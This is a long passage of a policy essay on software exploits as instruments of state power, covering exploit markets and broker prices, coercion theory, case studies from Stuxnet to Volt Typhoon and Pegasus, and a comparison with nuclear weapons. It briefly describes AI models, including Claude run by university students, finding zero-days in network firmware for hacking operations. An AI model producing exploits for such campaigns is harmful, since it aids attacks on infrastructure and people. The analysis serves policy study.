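# Exploits as Instruments of State Power and the Case for Controlling Them as Weapons

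## What an exploit is, how states get one, and the argument for controlling it

An exploit is code, or sometimes only a technique, that uses a flaw in software or hardware to make a computer do what its owner forbids. Intelligence services use exploits to read a target's messages, police forces use them to unlock seized phones, and militaries use them to get into networks they may want to disrupt in a war. Finding flaws and writing exploits has become a billion-dollar international industry over about twenty years, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study of how the United States and China buy exploits. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws and writes exploits largely on its own. The announcement gave new force to an older argument that exploits give states power over one another, somewhat as nuclear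 weapons do, and that governments should control them accordingly.

### The life of a flaw

Suppose a programmer writing the part of a phone's operating system that opens pictures forgets to check the size of the incoming file. The phone works, the tests pass, and the maker ships the mistake to several hundred million people. The phone now has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid, and nobody knows about it. Such a flaw can go unnoticed for years. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, recounts how Mythos found one in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, that was 17 years old.

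A researcher reading through the code notices the missing check. According to DeSombre Bernsen, the researcher must then find out whether the flaw allows anything useful, whether an exploit for it works every time or sometimes alerts the phone's owner, and whether it works on one version of the product or many. If the exploit works, the researcher has a zero-day. The term can mean either a vulnerability that the maker does not know about and for which no fix exists, or an exploit for one. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix the flaw.

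Estimates of the labour an exploit takes vary widely. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees spoke of six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) drew on a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and found a median of 22 days. That figure excludes the time spent finding an exploitable flaw, and phone and browser makers have added many defences since.

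One of those defences confines the picture-opening program, so our flaw gives an intruder control of that program and little else. To reach the messages or the microphone, the intruder needs another flaw to escape the confinement, and perhaps one more to take control of the whole phone. Several exploits used in sequence are called an exploit chain. Apple notes that commercial spyware typically links many vulnerabilities in this way. Fixing one of them can stop the whole chain from working.

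A government buys the finished chain and uses it in secret against a few people. It has reason to use the chain sparingly, because a failed attempt can leave suspicious traces on the target's device. Someone may eventually notice the attacks. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* that in September 2026 Meta's product security team told Apple about a zero-day in CoreGraphics, Apple's software for drawing images, and Apple released updates for its phones and computers. Each update included a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability.

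The patch protects only the machines on which someone installs it. The exploit still works on all the others, and more people can now write one, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. The trade calls a known flaw of this kind an n-day. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* gives an example of attackers using one. Ivanti, whose gateways let staff connect to company networks from outside, patched a serious flaw on 11 February 2025. A hacking group that analysts track as UNC5221 began breaking in through it in mid-March, weeks after the fix became available. Old flaws are enough against targets that don't patch diligently, but Ablon and Bogart observe that attackers need zero-days for those that do.

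Some owners cannot patch quickly. Operators of power and water systems may go months or years between shutdowns, and some old software no longer has a maker to write the patch. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, and Michael Sulmeyer, who formerly ran cyber policy at the Pentagon, discuss the problem in the ChinaTalk interview *Mythos and National Power*.

### Why an exploit is not yet an operation

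An exploit may finish running in a second, but the intruder can then install an implant, software that stays on the device to maintain access, receive commands and send data out. According to TrendAI, UNC5221 left several such tools on Ivanti devices, including one that provided a hidden login, one that deleted log entries and one that reinstalled the others. Patching the flaw blocks further intrusions through it but does not by itself remove an implant already installed.

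DeSombre Bernsen counts three kinds of purpose-built software in an operation: the exploit, the implant and the command system through which operators control the implant. The Atlantic Council's *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (2021) also treats the exploit as one part of a longer chain. In 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, divided the operators' work into steps that Sulmeyer repeats in the ChinaTalk interview: study the target, get in, stay in without discovery, move through the network to the machine that matters, and produce the effect, such as stolen files or a blackout. An exploit helps most with getting in, but even that step often doesn't require one. Krishnan notes that the criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021 used a password from an earlier breach.

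The phrase "offensive cyber capability" refers to everything together: the people, tools, access and exploits with which a state breaks into other parties' systems.

### Where states get exploits

Some governments write their own exploits. The United States has highly sophisticated in-house teams, but DeSombre Bernsen reports that internal supply has been falling while demand rises, and that both American and Chinese intelligence agencies now rely more on private firms.

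In the United States, those firms include large defence contractors such as RTX and L3Harris, which pass much of the work to small research companies. Some suppliers sell annual subscriptions to everything they find, while others sell a complete spying service to customers who could not run an operation themselves. Commercial vendors with government customers accounted for about half of the zero-days that Google found in use in 2023 and 2024, though that count excludes any that went undetected. Magnet Forensics, a Canadian supplier, has more than 6,000 public and private organisations as clients in 100 countries, according to the Ukrainian report *iPhone-Hacking Firm Accuses Former Employee of Stealing Secrets* (Sizov, 2026).

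Brokers buy exploits from researchers who have no government contacts, then resell them. A few publish the prices they will pay. TrendAI collected the price lists that were public in early 2026, including one from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. In the table, "zero-click" means the victim does not have to open or tap anything.

| Target | Crowdfense's offer (US dollars) |
|---|---|
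| iPhone, zero-click chain | 5–7 million |
| Android phone, zero-click chain | 5 million |
| Chrome browser on a desktop computer, full chain | 1.5 million |
| Windows, zero-click chain | 1 million |
| Microsoft Exchange mail server | 250,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | 100,000 |
| Home router (D-Link, TP-Link, Netgear) | 50,000 |

For comparison, Apple's top award for a zero-click chain is $2 million. TrendAI, which buys flaws to get them fixed, says brokers pay more because the flaws they buy stay secret and usable. It also thinks exploits for firewalls and routers are cheap for the access they provide, which makes them attractive to states that do not mind losing one.

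Exploit brokers' price lists are partly advertising. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has offered up to $20 million for phone exploits, and that its chief executive said rivals probably paid more than their listed prices. Red Hot Cyber attributes the general rise in prices to demand and to better-defended devices. Middlemen also add a markup. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a flaw bought from an uninformed researcher for $100,000 might cost the final customer $750,000 to $1 million. Neither the researcher nor the customer can be sure that no middleman has sold the same flaw more than once.

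China also learns of flaws by requiring that they be reported. Its 2021 rules, summarised in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, forbid people to sell or publish information on security flaws in network products, and give vendors two days to pass each report they receive to the industry ministry. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, lists the two-day window as still in force. The duty formally falls on the vendor, but a researcher who tells a vendor about a flaw is in effect telling the state, usually before a patch exists. Researchers quoted in Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* found that the information then becomes available to the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. Flaws found in domestic hacking contests have gone straight to the police ministry since 2018, according to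 DeSombre Bernsen.

The newest source of exploits is AI models. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, describes an operation partly run by undergraduates at a Chinese university, who ran Anthropic's Claude around the clock on the firmware of network appliances. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If a dozen of these proved real and usable, and sold at the prices Crowdfense lists for exploits of Cisco equipment, they would be worth over a million dollars in total.

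### The argument in five claims

The case for treating exploits as weapons is rarely set out in full. Written as a series of steps, it goes like this.

1. Exploits give states leverage, the ability to change what another state does or the terms on which it bargains. A state inside a rival's ministries can learn its negotiating position. A state inside the rival's power grid can threaten to switch it off, which is coercion.
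2. The strongest offensive cyber capability works like nuclear weapons, as a step. Below some threshold, extra skill adds little. A state that crosses the threshold gains a great deal at once, and further improvement again changes little.
3. Exploits last long enough for this to matter. A government can plan around the power they give it, and its rivals have to do the same.
4. Governments should control whatever confers such power as they control weapons, with licences for export, limits on who may hold it, or treaties.
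5. Such control can work. Officials can say what counts as an exploit, keep it from the wrong buyers, and do so without crippling the people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

The last two do not follow from the first three, because something can be powerful and durable and still be nearly impossible to control through licensing.

Krishnan, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center and a US naval reserve intelligence officer, has made the boldest recent case for the claims about leverage and the comparison with nuclear weapons. He writes that nuclear weapons let a state coerce others in ways that once required defeating them in battle, and that Mythos could give nearly anyone a coercive power that until recently only the strongest governments had. He calls this a "step change", but says he does not mean that exploits kill on a nuclear scale. He proposes a single senior official with authority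 across agencies, compulsory sharing of information about flaws, and much faster patching, but does not ask for licences.

The idea of exploits as strategic weapons is older than AI models that write them. *Power and Predation in Cyberspace* (2015) suggested that "cyberweapons of mass destruction" could help to shift the global balance of power, but warned that using them on a large scale would be technically and organisationally hard. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* discusses zero-days under the heading of strategic weapons. DeSombre Bernsen distrusts analogies between cyber operations and other kinds of conflict, but she does compare zero-days to enriched uranium. She suggests judging whether a country can reach the hardest digital targets by how easily it can get zero-days, just as one would judge whether it can build a bomb by how easily it can get enriched uranium. Her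 main advice, though, is that Washington should secure a better supply of zero-days.

Evidence for the claims about control comes more from what governments do. In 2021 the United States put COSEINC, a Singaporean exploit firm, on a trade blacklist, and in 2024 Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, a set of talks on principles for buying, selling and using commercial hacking tools.

The main objection is that an exploit, unlike a warhead, may stop working once the enemy learns that it exists, because the enemy or the software's maker can remove the flaw. The more a state reveals about an exploit to make a threat believable, the more it helps the other side find and fix the flaw. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan grants that a model like Mythos may have some value for display, but he expects a government bent on offence to keep it quiet so that nobody looks for the flaws.

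Sellers also worry that disclosure will make an exploit less valuable. Magnet Forensics sued a former contractor and a rival firm in July 2026 after the rival published details of a flaw in two generations of iPhone chips. Magnet said in the complaint that publication had alerted Apple, allowed a possible fix and so reduced the flaw's value to customers, Sizov reports. A judge ordered the exploit taken offline, according to Chawake (2026) in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces 'unpatchable' iPhone hack offline*.

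Critics extend the point to licensing, arguing that a rule written for missiles assumes the weapon will stay dangerous while officials study the application, whereas an exploit may be worthless by the time they decide. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* rejects the nuclear comparison for a different reason. It calls equating AI with nuclear weapons "sloppy thinking", arguing that no AI product threatens human existence, and it doubts that patching can secure networks with so many flaws. Krishnan shares that doubt and thinks it weakens the critics' objection. When he wrote in April 2026, fewer than one percent of the vulnerabilities that Mythos had found had a patch.

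## Leverage: what power exploits give one state over another

A state with capable hackers can seek leverage over another in five ways. It can threaten to damage the other state's systems unless it gets what it wants. It can sabotage them without making any threat. It can spy, and use what it learns to bargain or fight better. It can pre-position by gaining hidden access in peacetime and saving it for a crisis. It can supply hacking tools to some governments and refuse them to others. Krishnan's case for treating Mythos as a source of coercive power depends mostly on threats, and exploits are less suited to threats than to any of the other four uses.

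### What a threat needs

The standard account comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished in *Arms and Influence* (1966) between taking something by force and getting it by threatening to cause pain. An army can seize a port without the owner's cooperation, but a government that threatens to bomb a city unless its rulers give up the port needs them to comply. It would rather not drop the bombs, because its leverage comes from the damage it can still do.

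Schelling also distinguished two kinds of threat. Deterrence is meant to keep the other side from acting, as when a state warns that it will answer an invasion with war. Compellence, a word he coined, is meant to make the other side act, for instance by withdrawing its troops. Compellence tends to be harder. A state can deter by issuing a warning and waiting, but to compel it has to set a deadline, or the target will stall. A target that gives in also does so publicly, while a deterred government can always claim it never planned to invade.

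In either case the target has to believe that the other state can do the harm, that it will do it if refused, and that it will hold back if obeyed. Soldiers and ships help convince the target. *Overcoming the Cyber Weapons Paradox* (Goines 2017) gives the example of a state that masses troops on its border to show that it will resist an invasion. The troops are also better placed to fight there, so the state loses little by showing them.

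An exploit loses much of its value as a threat when a state proves it has one, because the proof helps the target fix the flaw. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that leaving out the details doesn't solve the problem, because a state with no access to the target's systems could make the same vague threat.

### State A threatens state B's power grid

Suppose state A has used an exploit to get into the computers that control part of state B's power grid. A wants B to cancel an arms sale to A's neighbour. A blackout would cost B $200 million and cancelling the sale would cost it $50 million (all the figures in this example are invented). B compares the chance of a blackout if it refuses with the chance of one if it agrees. Giving in makes sense only if

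(chance if B refuses − chance if B agrees) × $200 million > $50 million.

The gap between the two chances therefore has to exceed 25 percentage points.

A's foreign minister begins with a vague threat, remarking that B's infrastructure may not be as safe as B thinks. B has heard such remarks before from states that couldn't act on them, and puts the chance of a blackout at 10 percent. Even if agreeing to A's demand removed that risk entirely, the reduction would be too small to change B's decision. B goes ahead with the sale and tells its grid operators to check their systems.

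A then sends B's ambassador a screenshot from a named control centre. B no longer doubts that A got in, but it also knows where to look. Within a day its engineers disconnect the centre from outside networks, change the passwords and send crews to run the substations by hand. The chance of a blackout falls to 5 percent. A has lost its access, and if B reports the flaw to the software's maker, the patch may shut A out of other countries' grids as well.

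A might instead stage a demonstration by cutting the power to one district for an hour, then give B two days to cancel the sale. B now knows that A is able and willing to cause a blackout. Suppose B's engineers would need three weeks to search the rest of the grid. B might then put the chance of a larger blackout at 60 percent if it refuses. Agreeing would not remove the risk, because A cannot prove that it has removed all its implants, and it could return next month with another demand. If B puts the chance of a blackout after agreeing at 20 percent, agreeing lowers the risk by 40 points, which is worth $80 million to B, so B gives in.

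The demonstration can also make B less willing to give in, because voters who have just been through a blackout may punish a government that concedes to the attacker. If that raises B's cost of yielding from $50 million to $100 million, B refuses.

A state can sometimes coerce with access it has revealed, if it has several separate ways in and the target is slow to find them. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that some operations may be hard to undo in the time that matters, for example where the attacker has put implants in hardware that is difficult to reach. They also point to ransomware, which works even though the victim knows about the attack, because the criminals ask for less than the cost of rebuilding the system. Operators of power and water systems are slow to patch them, which should also give an attacker more time to use its access, though an operator that can't patch a machine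 can often disconnect it.

### Shaping, signalling and the price of secrecy

In his 2020 book *The Hacker and the State*, Ben Buchanan compares statecraft to poker. A player can signal by betting in a way that conveys something about their hand and so changes how opponents play. A player can also shape the game by stacking the deck or stealing a look at someone else's cards. Buchanan argues that hacking works well for shaping but poorly for signalling. For example, a state that copies a rival's negotiating brief improves its own position whether or not the rival finds out.

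Gartzke and Lindsay make a similar distinction between "winning" and "warning", and they explain how secrecy affects bargaining. They start from a theory of war in which two states that agree about who would win have good reason to settle, because fighting would hurt them both. War becomes likely when their expectations differ.

Another invented example shows how an exploit can cause that. A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. B thinks the odds are even, so it expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting and will refuse any settlement that gives it less. A secretly holds an exploit that would blind B's radar, and puts its own chance of victory at 75 percent. It expects 65 from fighting, so it will leave B no more than 35, and no division satisfies both. If B knew about the exploit, it would expect only 15 from a war, and both sides would accept a settlement that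 gave B between 15 and 35. But if it knew, B would also fix the radar. Gartzke and Lindsay compare this to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. Japan could not use its planned attack as a threat, because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet.

On this view, an exploit that would help a state win a war may give that state no extra bargaining power beforehand, and may even make the war more likely.

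Goines describes a call from the head of US Cyber Command for "loud" cyber weapons, which a victim could easily discover and trace to the United States. Using them would show what the United States can do and which targets it means to defend. Goines supports the idea but warns that open use can make a weapon useless and may spoil another agency's covert operation. He wants agencies to agree beforehand on which exploits to use up.

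Britain has tried a kind of signal that reveals less. In November 2026 it publicly confirmed offensive cyber operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to International Business Times' *Britain Confirms Cyber Operations Against 4 US Adversaries* (2026). Naming the countries adds to Britain's reputation without telling any of them which machine to fix. Gartzke and Lindsay think a reputation for skill may discourage serious attacks in general, or at least make rivals a little paranoid. They suspect the United States gained such a reputation from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks, although its officials had wanted neither. A reputation is much less useful in a particular crisis, when the target needs to know what the other side can do at that moment.

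Iran's behaviour in 2026 comes closer to the example of the grid. In July at least 12 American states reported attacks on industrial controllers at water and wastewater utilities, some of which lost pressure, and in August *The Telegraph* reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) recounts both. Also in August, a spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guard said on state television that if anyone threatened Iran again, American power lines, power plants and computers would be at risk. The threat was vague, but recent attacks made it more credible. *AI CYBERATTACK* (Shalev, 2026) quotes it and notes that American strikes on Iran and the economic blockade continued afterwards. They might have been heavier without the threat.

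Shalev also suggested that Iran was behind the failure of three large networks within six days in November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, reported that officials told Congress the disruptions came from routine maintenance and patching. A vague threat can gain credibility from accidents in this way, at least among the public, but it will do little to sway a government that can find out what broke.

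### Sabotage

The best-known case of sabotage by exploit is Stuxnet, which most accounts describe as a joint American and Israeli operation against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The malware used four zero-days in Windows. It altered the speed of the centrifuges until they failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. Gartzke and Lindsay estimate that the malware took years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010, and patches followed within weeks.

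Estimates of Stuxnet's effect differ. American officials told *The New York Times* that it had set Iran's nuclear programme back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics answer that Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and that its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, but only after years of sanctions and negotiation, and nobody has shown how much Stuxnet contributed. The attackers made no demand and depended on Iran not knowing what was happening, so in Schelling's terms they used force to delay the programme rather than coercing Iran into delaying it.

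Russia's attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply were easier to see. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over operators' workstations at three regional power companies and opened the circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, until crews closed the breakers by hand. The hackers got in with deceptive emails and stolen passwords, without needing a zero-day. In December 2016, the same group used purpose-built malware against a transmission station near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's power consumption for roughly an hour. The US Justice Department later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

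If the blackouts were meant as a message, its meaning was unclear. Some analysts took the first blackout as a reply to saboteurs who had cut the power lines to Russian-occupied Crimea a month earlier. Moscow denied responsibility and made no demands, and Ukraine didn't change its policy towards Russia. Gartzke and Lindsay note that in Ukraine, as in Iran, a stronger state had probed a weaker one for years and then attacked with restraint.

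The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company whose service Ukraine's army used, had an obvious purpose. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022, hackers used a badly configured remote-access system to enter the network that managed Viasat's European service, then sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems. As a side effect, thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote monitoring. A Ukrainian cyber official first described a huge loss of communications, then explained that the army had mostly relied on other links. Ukraine kept fighting, and within days it had terminals from Starlink, a rival satellite service.

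The 2015 blackout and the Viasat attack both began with more ordinary methods than a zero-day, so a licence requirement for exploits would probably not have prevented either.

### Espionage and armed force

Spying gives leverage without the target's knowledge, so it avoids the trouble with threats. One well-documented example is the UN Security Council's vote on sanctions against Iran in June 2010. According to a National Security Agency document that Snowden leaked, Susan Rice, then the American ambassador, said the agency's intercepts helped her learn when other delegates were being truthful and what their real positions were. The resolution passed with twelve votes in favour. The intercepts did not all come from hacking, and Washington might have won the vote anyway, but the document shows how a state can use stolen information to gain an advantage in negotiations.

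In more recent cases, the theft is usually clear, but how the state benefited is a guess. Before trade talks in the summer of 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers impersonated John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, and sent malware to American trade groups, law firms and agencies. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that analysts suspected the hackers were trying to tilt the talks in China's favor. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* reports that China's Salt Typhoon group penetrated American telephone networks so deeply that two years later the United States could not say with confidence that it had removed the intruders.

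In its 2026 operations, the United States used espionage and sabotage to support armed force. On 3 January American troops seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command had helped suppress the country's defences. President Trump said "the lights of Caracas were largely turned off due to a certain expertise". When Breaking Defense (2026) asked Cyber Command what it had done, the command referred the question to the Defense Department.

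*The New York Times* went further and reported that cyber weapons had knocked out power, radar and handheld radios, according to DefenseScoop. A commentary republished by Wired-Gov is more cautious, noting that the official remarks leave open whether Cyber Command supplied reconnaissance, disruption or both. *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects 'at the Forefront'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Navy electronic warfare aircraft also took part. Their jamming could account for some of the radar and radio outages.

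The CIA has spoken more openly about spying. *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) reports a speech by Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director. Ellis said that the raid to capture Maduro was possible only because of intelligence built on cyber operations, and that this intelligence let special forces seize him within four minutes of landing.

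The official account of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, is again broad. Caine called Cyber Command and Space Command "first movers" and said they had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors. Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) describes his statement as lacking detail. Bombers, missiles and jammers were used in the same hours. In April General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, cited both campaigns as prime examples of combined cyber and physical attack. He also said his command had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before. His testimony is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), where the committee's chairman calls cyber capabilities a "force multiplier".

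These officials run or fund the units they praise, and none of them has said publicly which exploits, if any, the operations used. If their accounts are accurate, hacking made an attack easier, but the United States still sent soldiers to capture Maduro. This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's view that cyber operations add to other kinds of power and rarely replace them, so that a strong state gains more from an exploit than a weak one.

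### Access held in reserve

Since May 2023 the United States has warned about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that breaks into infrastructure and then mostly waits. It has often got in through flaws in routers, firewalls and similar equipment, then used stolen passwords and the network's own administrative tools so that its activity looks normal. American agencies and their allies reported in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water systems, in places such as Guam, the site of major American bases. Many held little worth stealing, so officials concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them.

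Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's top cyber policy official, made the same argument to the Senate Armed Services Committee. She said that adversaries had moved beyond espionage and theft and were planting disruptive capabilities to hinder military deployments and cause chaos in a crisis. Using those capabilities in wartime would be sabotage. It is harder to say whether the access gives China any power while it remains unused.

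In *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report from September 2026, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that China pre-positions malware to gain leverage in peacetime as well as to wreak havoc in a war. They write that the United States lacks both the defences and the credible deterrent to counter this. American operations have disrupted individual campaigns without seriously reducing China's capacity, and attempts to deter China have not changed its behaviour. The report proposes remedies including compulsory sharing of threat information, more offensive operations against Chinese hackers, sanctions and liability for companies that sell insecure products.

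Such access works as a threat only if Washington knows about it, and in Volt Typhoon's case it does, because American investigators found it. This changes the problem that state A faced, since China did not have to reveal anything. The intrusions that the United States has discovered are evidence of others it may have missed, and the more thoroughly American agencies publicise their discoveries, the more credible the threat becomes.

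Chinese diplomats have reportedly acknowledged infiltrating American infrastructure to gain leverage over Washington's support for Taiwan, according to CNAS. *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story in April 2025, reported that the remarks, made at a meeting in Geneva, were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but that the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning. Beijing publicly denies any part in Volt Typhoon. The remarks look like an attempt at a vague threat, backed by access that the United States had already confirmed.

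It is unclear whether this worked, since no one has publicly traced an American concession over Taiwan to it. The visible American response has been to act against the hackers. American authorities disabled a Chinese botnet in 2024, removed malware from more than 4,000 computers in 2025, and in August 2026 seized platforms that hackers had used against NASA and the Federal Reserve, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*. A crisis over Taiwan would test the leverage, because a president who wanted to send ships would have to consider that the water supply near the ports might fail. Ferren and colleagues offer good evidence of China's access and a plausible account of its aims, but the peacetime leverage is an inference from the two.

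### Hacking tools as diplomatic currency

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, lets a government read the messages on a target's phone and switch on its microphone. NSO needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry for each foreign sale, so the Israeli government can decide which foreign governments get Pegasus.

In January 2022, Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti published an investigation in *The New York Times Magazine* into how Israel used this power. Panama's government had Pegasus installed in 2012, and that November Panama was one of nine countries to vote against upgrading Palestine's status at the United Nations. Mexico also moved towards Israel in UN votes after it bought Pegasus. The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco, which established relations with Israel in 2020 under the Abraham Accords, had all gained access to Pegasus.

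The Saudi case best shows how this leverage works, and that it runs in both directions. In 2020 Israel's defence ministry declined to renew Saudi Arabia's licence because of abuses. NSO could then no longer maintain the system, and it began to fail. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the ministry soon restored the licence. At the time, Saudi Arabia was letting Israeli aircraft cross its airspace on the way to the Gulf, a valuable concession that it could have withdrawn.

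A state can also benefit from denying exploits to other states or limiting how they use them. Israel blocked Ukraine from getting Pegasus and Estonia from using it against Russian phones, apparently to avoid angering Moscow.

These episodes do not prove that selling Pegasus won Israel any political favours. Panama's president was already friendly to Israel, and the Gulf states shared Israel's fear of Iran and wanted American weapons. Netanyahu's office denied that he had traded the system for favours. Bergman and Mazzetti's evidence is mostly the timing of events and what officials told them in interviews. Still, the Saudi telephone call is hard to explain unless the crown prince badly wanted the licence back.

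Supplying tools also avoids the weakness that undermines threats, because the customer knows what it is buying and Israel can promise or withhold the service without revealing the flaws it relies on. The short life of an exploit helps the supplier, since the customer needs a new one each time Apple or Google fixes a flaw and so depends on the supplier's goodwill for as long as it wants to keep spying. A government that sold tanks would have much less hold over the buyer a year later. However, this leverage works on friends and potential friends, and Israel could not have used it to coerce Iran.

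### How often cyber operations win concessions

The cases above are famous, so they may not be typical. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness tried to count more systematically, gathering publicly reported cyber incidents between pairs of rival states from 2000 to 2014. They sorted each incident by its aim: disruption (low-effort harassment, such as flooding a website with traffic), espionage, or degradation (serious damage to the target's systems or abilities). They also rated its severity and recorded whether the target then made a concession.

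Of 192 incidents, 11 (just under 6 percent) led to a concession. Operations meant to degrade the target won concessions more often than the rest. Valeriano and his co-authors stress that the successes came alongside other pressure, such as sanctions, diplomacy or military threats, and regard hacking as a supplement to those tools.

The overall concession rate may understate how often coercion works, because most of the 192 operations were not attempts at coercion. A spy who copies blueprints, for example, isn't demanding anything. If half the operations involved no demand and produced none of the concessions, the rate among the rest would be about 11 percent, which is higher but still low.

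Studies of economic sanctions offer a rough comparison. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 115 cases and judged 40 of them, about a third, at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the same 40 and accepted only five. Such rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a concession and how much of it they credit to the tool they are studying. The count of 11 cyber successes is uncertain for the same reason. A stricter or looser reading could lower or raise it, but so many operations produced no visible concession that hacking would still be unlikely to look like a reliable means of coercion.

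Other limits are more serious. The count stops in 2014, before the Ukrainian blackouts, the discovery of Volt Typhoon and AI models that write exploits. It leaves out allies, so sales like those of Pegasus don't appear. It includes only operations that somebody detected and reported. Above all, it can't capture successful deterrence. If fear of American hackers has kept some government from attacking the United States, there was no incident to count.

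Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett raise a broader objection in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). They argue that states rarely hack to extract concessions and instead take things directly, a little at a time, so that the gains add up. China did not need anyone's consent to copy the personnel records of millions of American federal employees, a theft that came to light in 2015. A count of concessions would record no gain from that operation. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the 6 percent that hacking gives states no power. But it does little to support Krishnan's argument, because if they are right, most of that power comes from something other than coercion.

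Fear of pre-positioned access is harder to assess. A president might soften a policy towards China because of what Volt Typhoon could do, and never tell anyone why. Such a decision could stay hidden until historians find it in the archives, so the claim that this fear gives China leverage is hard to refute, which is a reason to treat it as tentative. Fear can also reduce leverage, because a state that suspects hidden access to its grid can spend money on new equipment, manual controls and searches for intruders, each of which makes the access less valuable to the state that holds it.

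## The comparison with nuclear weapons: is offensive cyber capability a step function?

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a technology that changed, almost overnight, what one state could threaten to do to another. Krishnan argues that AI has now brought a similar change to hacking. If he is right, the poor record of cyber coercion up to 2014 is a bad guide to the future, because none of the states involved yet had the new capability.

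The answer also affects what controls could achieve. If offensive cyber capability has a threshold, keeping a rival just below it is worth a great deal of effort, as it is with a first atomic bomb. If capability grows gradually, the same effort only leaves the rival somewhat weaker than it would have been.

### What a step function is

A step function stays level, jumps, and then stays level again. If x is the amount of some resource and V(x) is its strategic value, then

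V(x) = a when x < T, and V(x) = b when x ≥ T,

where T is the threshold and b is much larger than a. A bridge over a river comes close. Ninety percent of a bridge carries nobody, a finished bridge carries everyone, and extra width helps only at busy times. Fuel in a truck has a graded value instead, since each extra litre takes the truck about as far as the one before.

Real capabilities don't jump at a single point, so the practical test for a step function is whether most of the gain falls within a narrow range, with little to gain on either side. A curve that keeps climbing fails this test, however steep it is. The result also depends on whether x is the number of weapons a state holds, the skill of its hackers or the ability of its AI models, since a step in one doesn't imply a step in the others.

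### Counting warheads and counting exploits

A state with no warheads cannot make a nuclear threat. A state with one deliverable warhead can destroy a city, though a rival might destroy the weapon first. Ten warheads, hidden or spread out, can make any attacker doubt that a first strike would destroy them all. A thousand would let the state aim at many more targets, including the rival's missiles, but ten already gave the rival a good reason not to attack.

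According to *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye 2011), Bernard Brodie and his colleagues argued in 1946 that having more bombs than the enemy would not guarantee an advantage, and that the important thing was a force that could survive an attack and hit back. Nye also cites McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser during the Cuban missile crisis, who later judged that a few Soviet bombs had deterred the United States in 1962 despite its overwhelming lead in numbers.

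Pentagon estimates from the 1960s, published in Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith's *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), show industrial damage levelling off as warheads are added. One hundred one-megaton warheads would have destroyed 59 percent of Soviet industry, 400 would have destroyed 76 percent, and 1,600 only 77 percent. Estimated deaths kept rising, from 37 million to 116 million, but it is hard to imagine a government that would accept 37 million deaths and not 116 million.

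The superpowers built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, as if a few were not enough, and American strategists argued for decades about whether a gap in numbers would embolden Moscow. Nye recalls Henry Kissinger's 1979 prediction that American nuclear weakness would make the Soviet Union take far more risks, and writes that the opposite happened. The claim that nuclear capability is a step function is therefore partly an interpretation, though a well-supported one.

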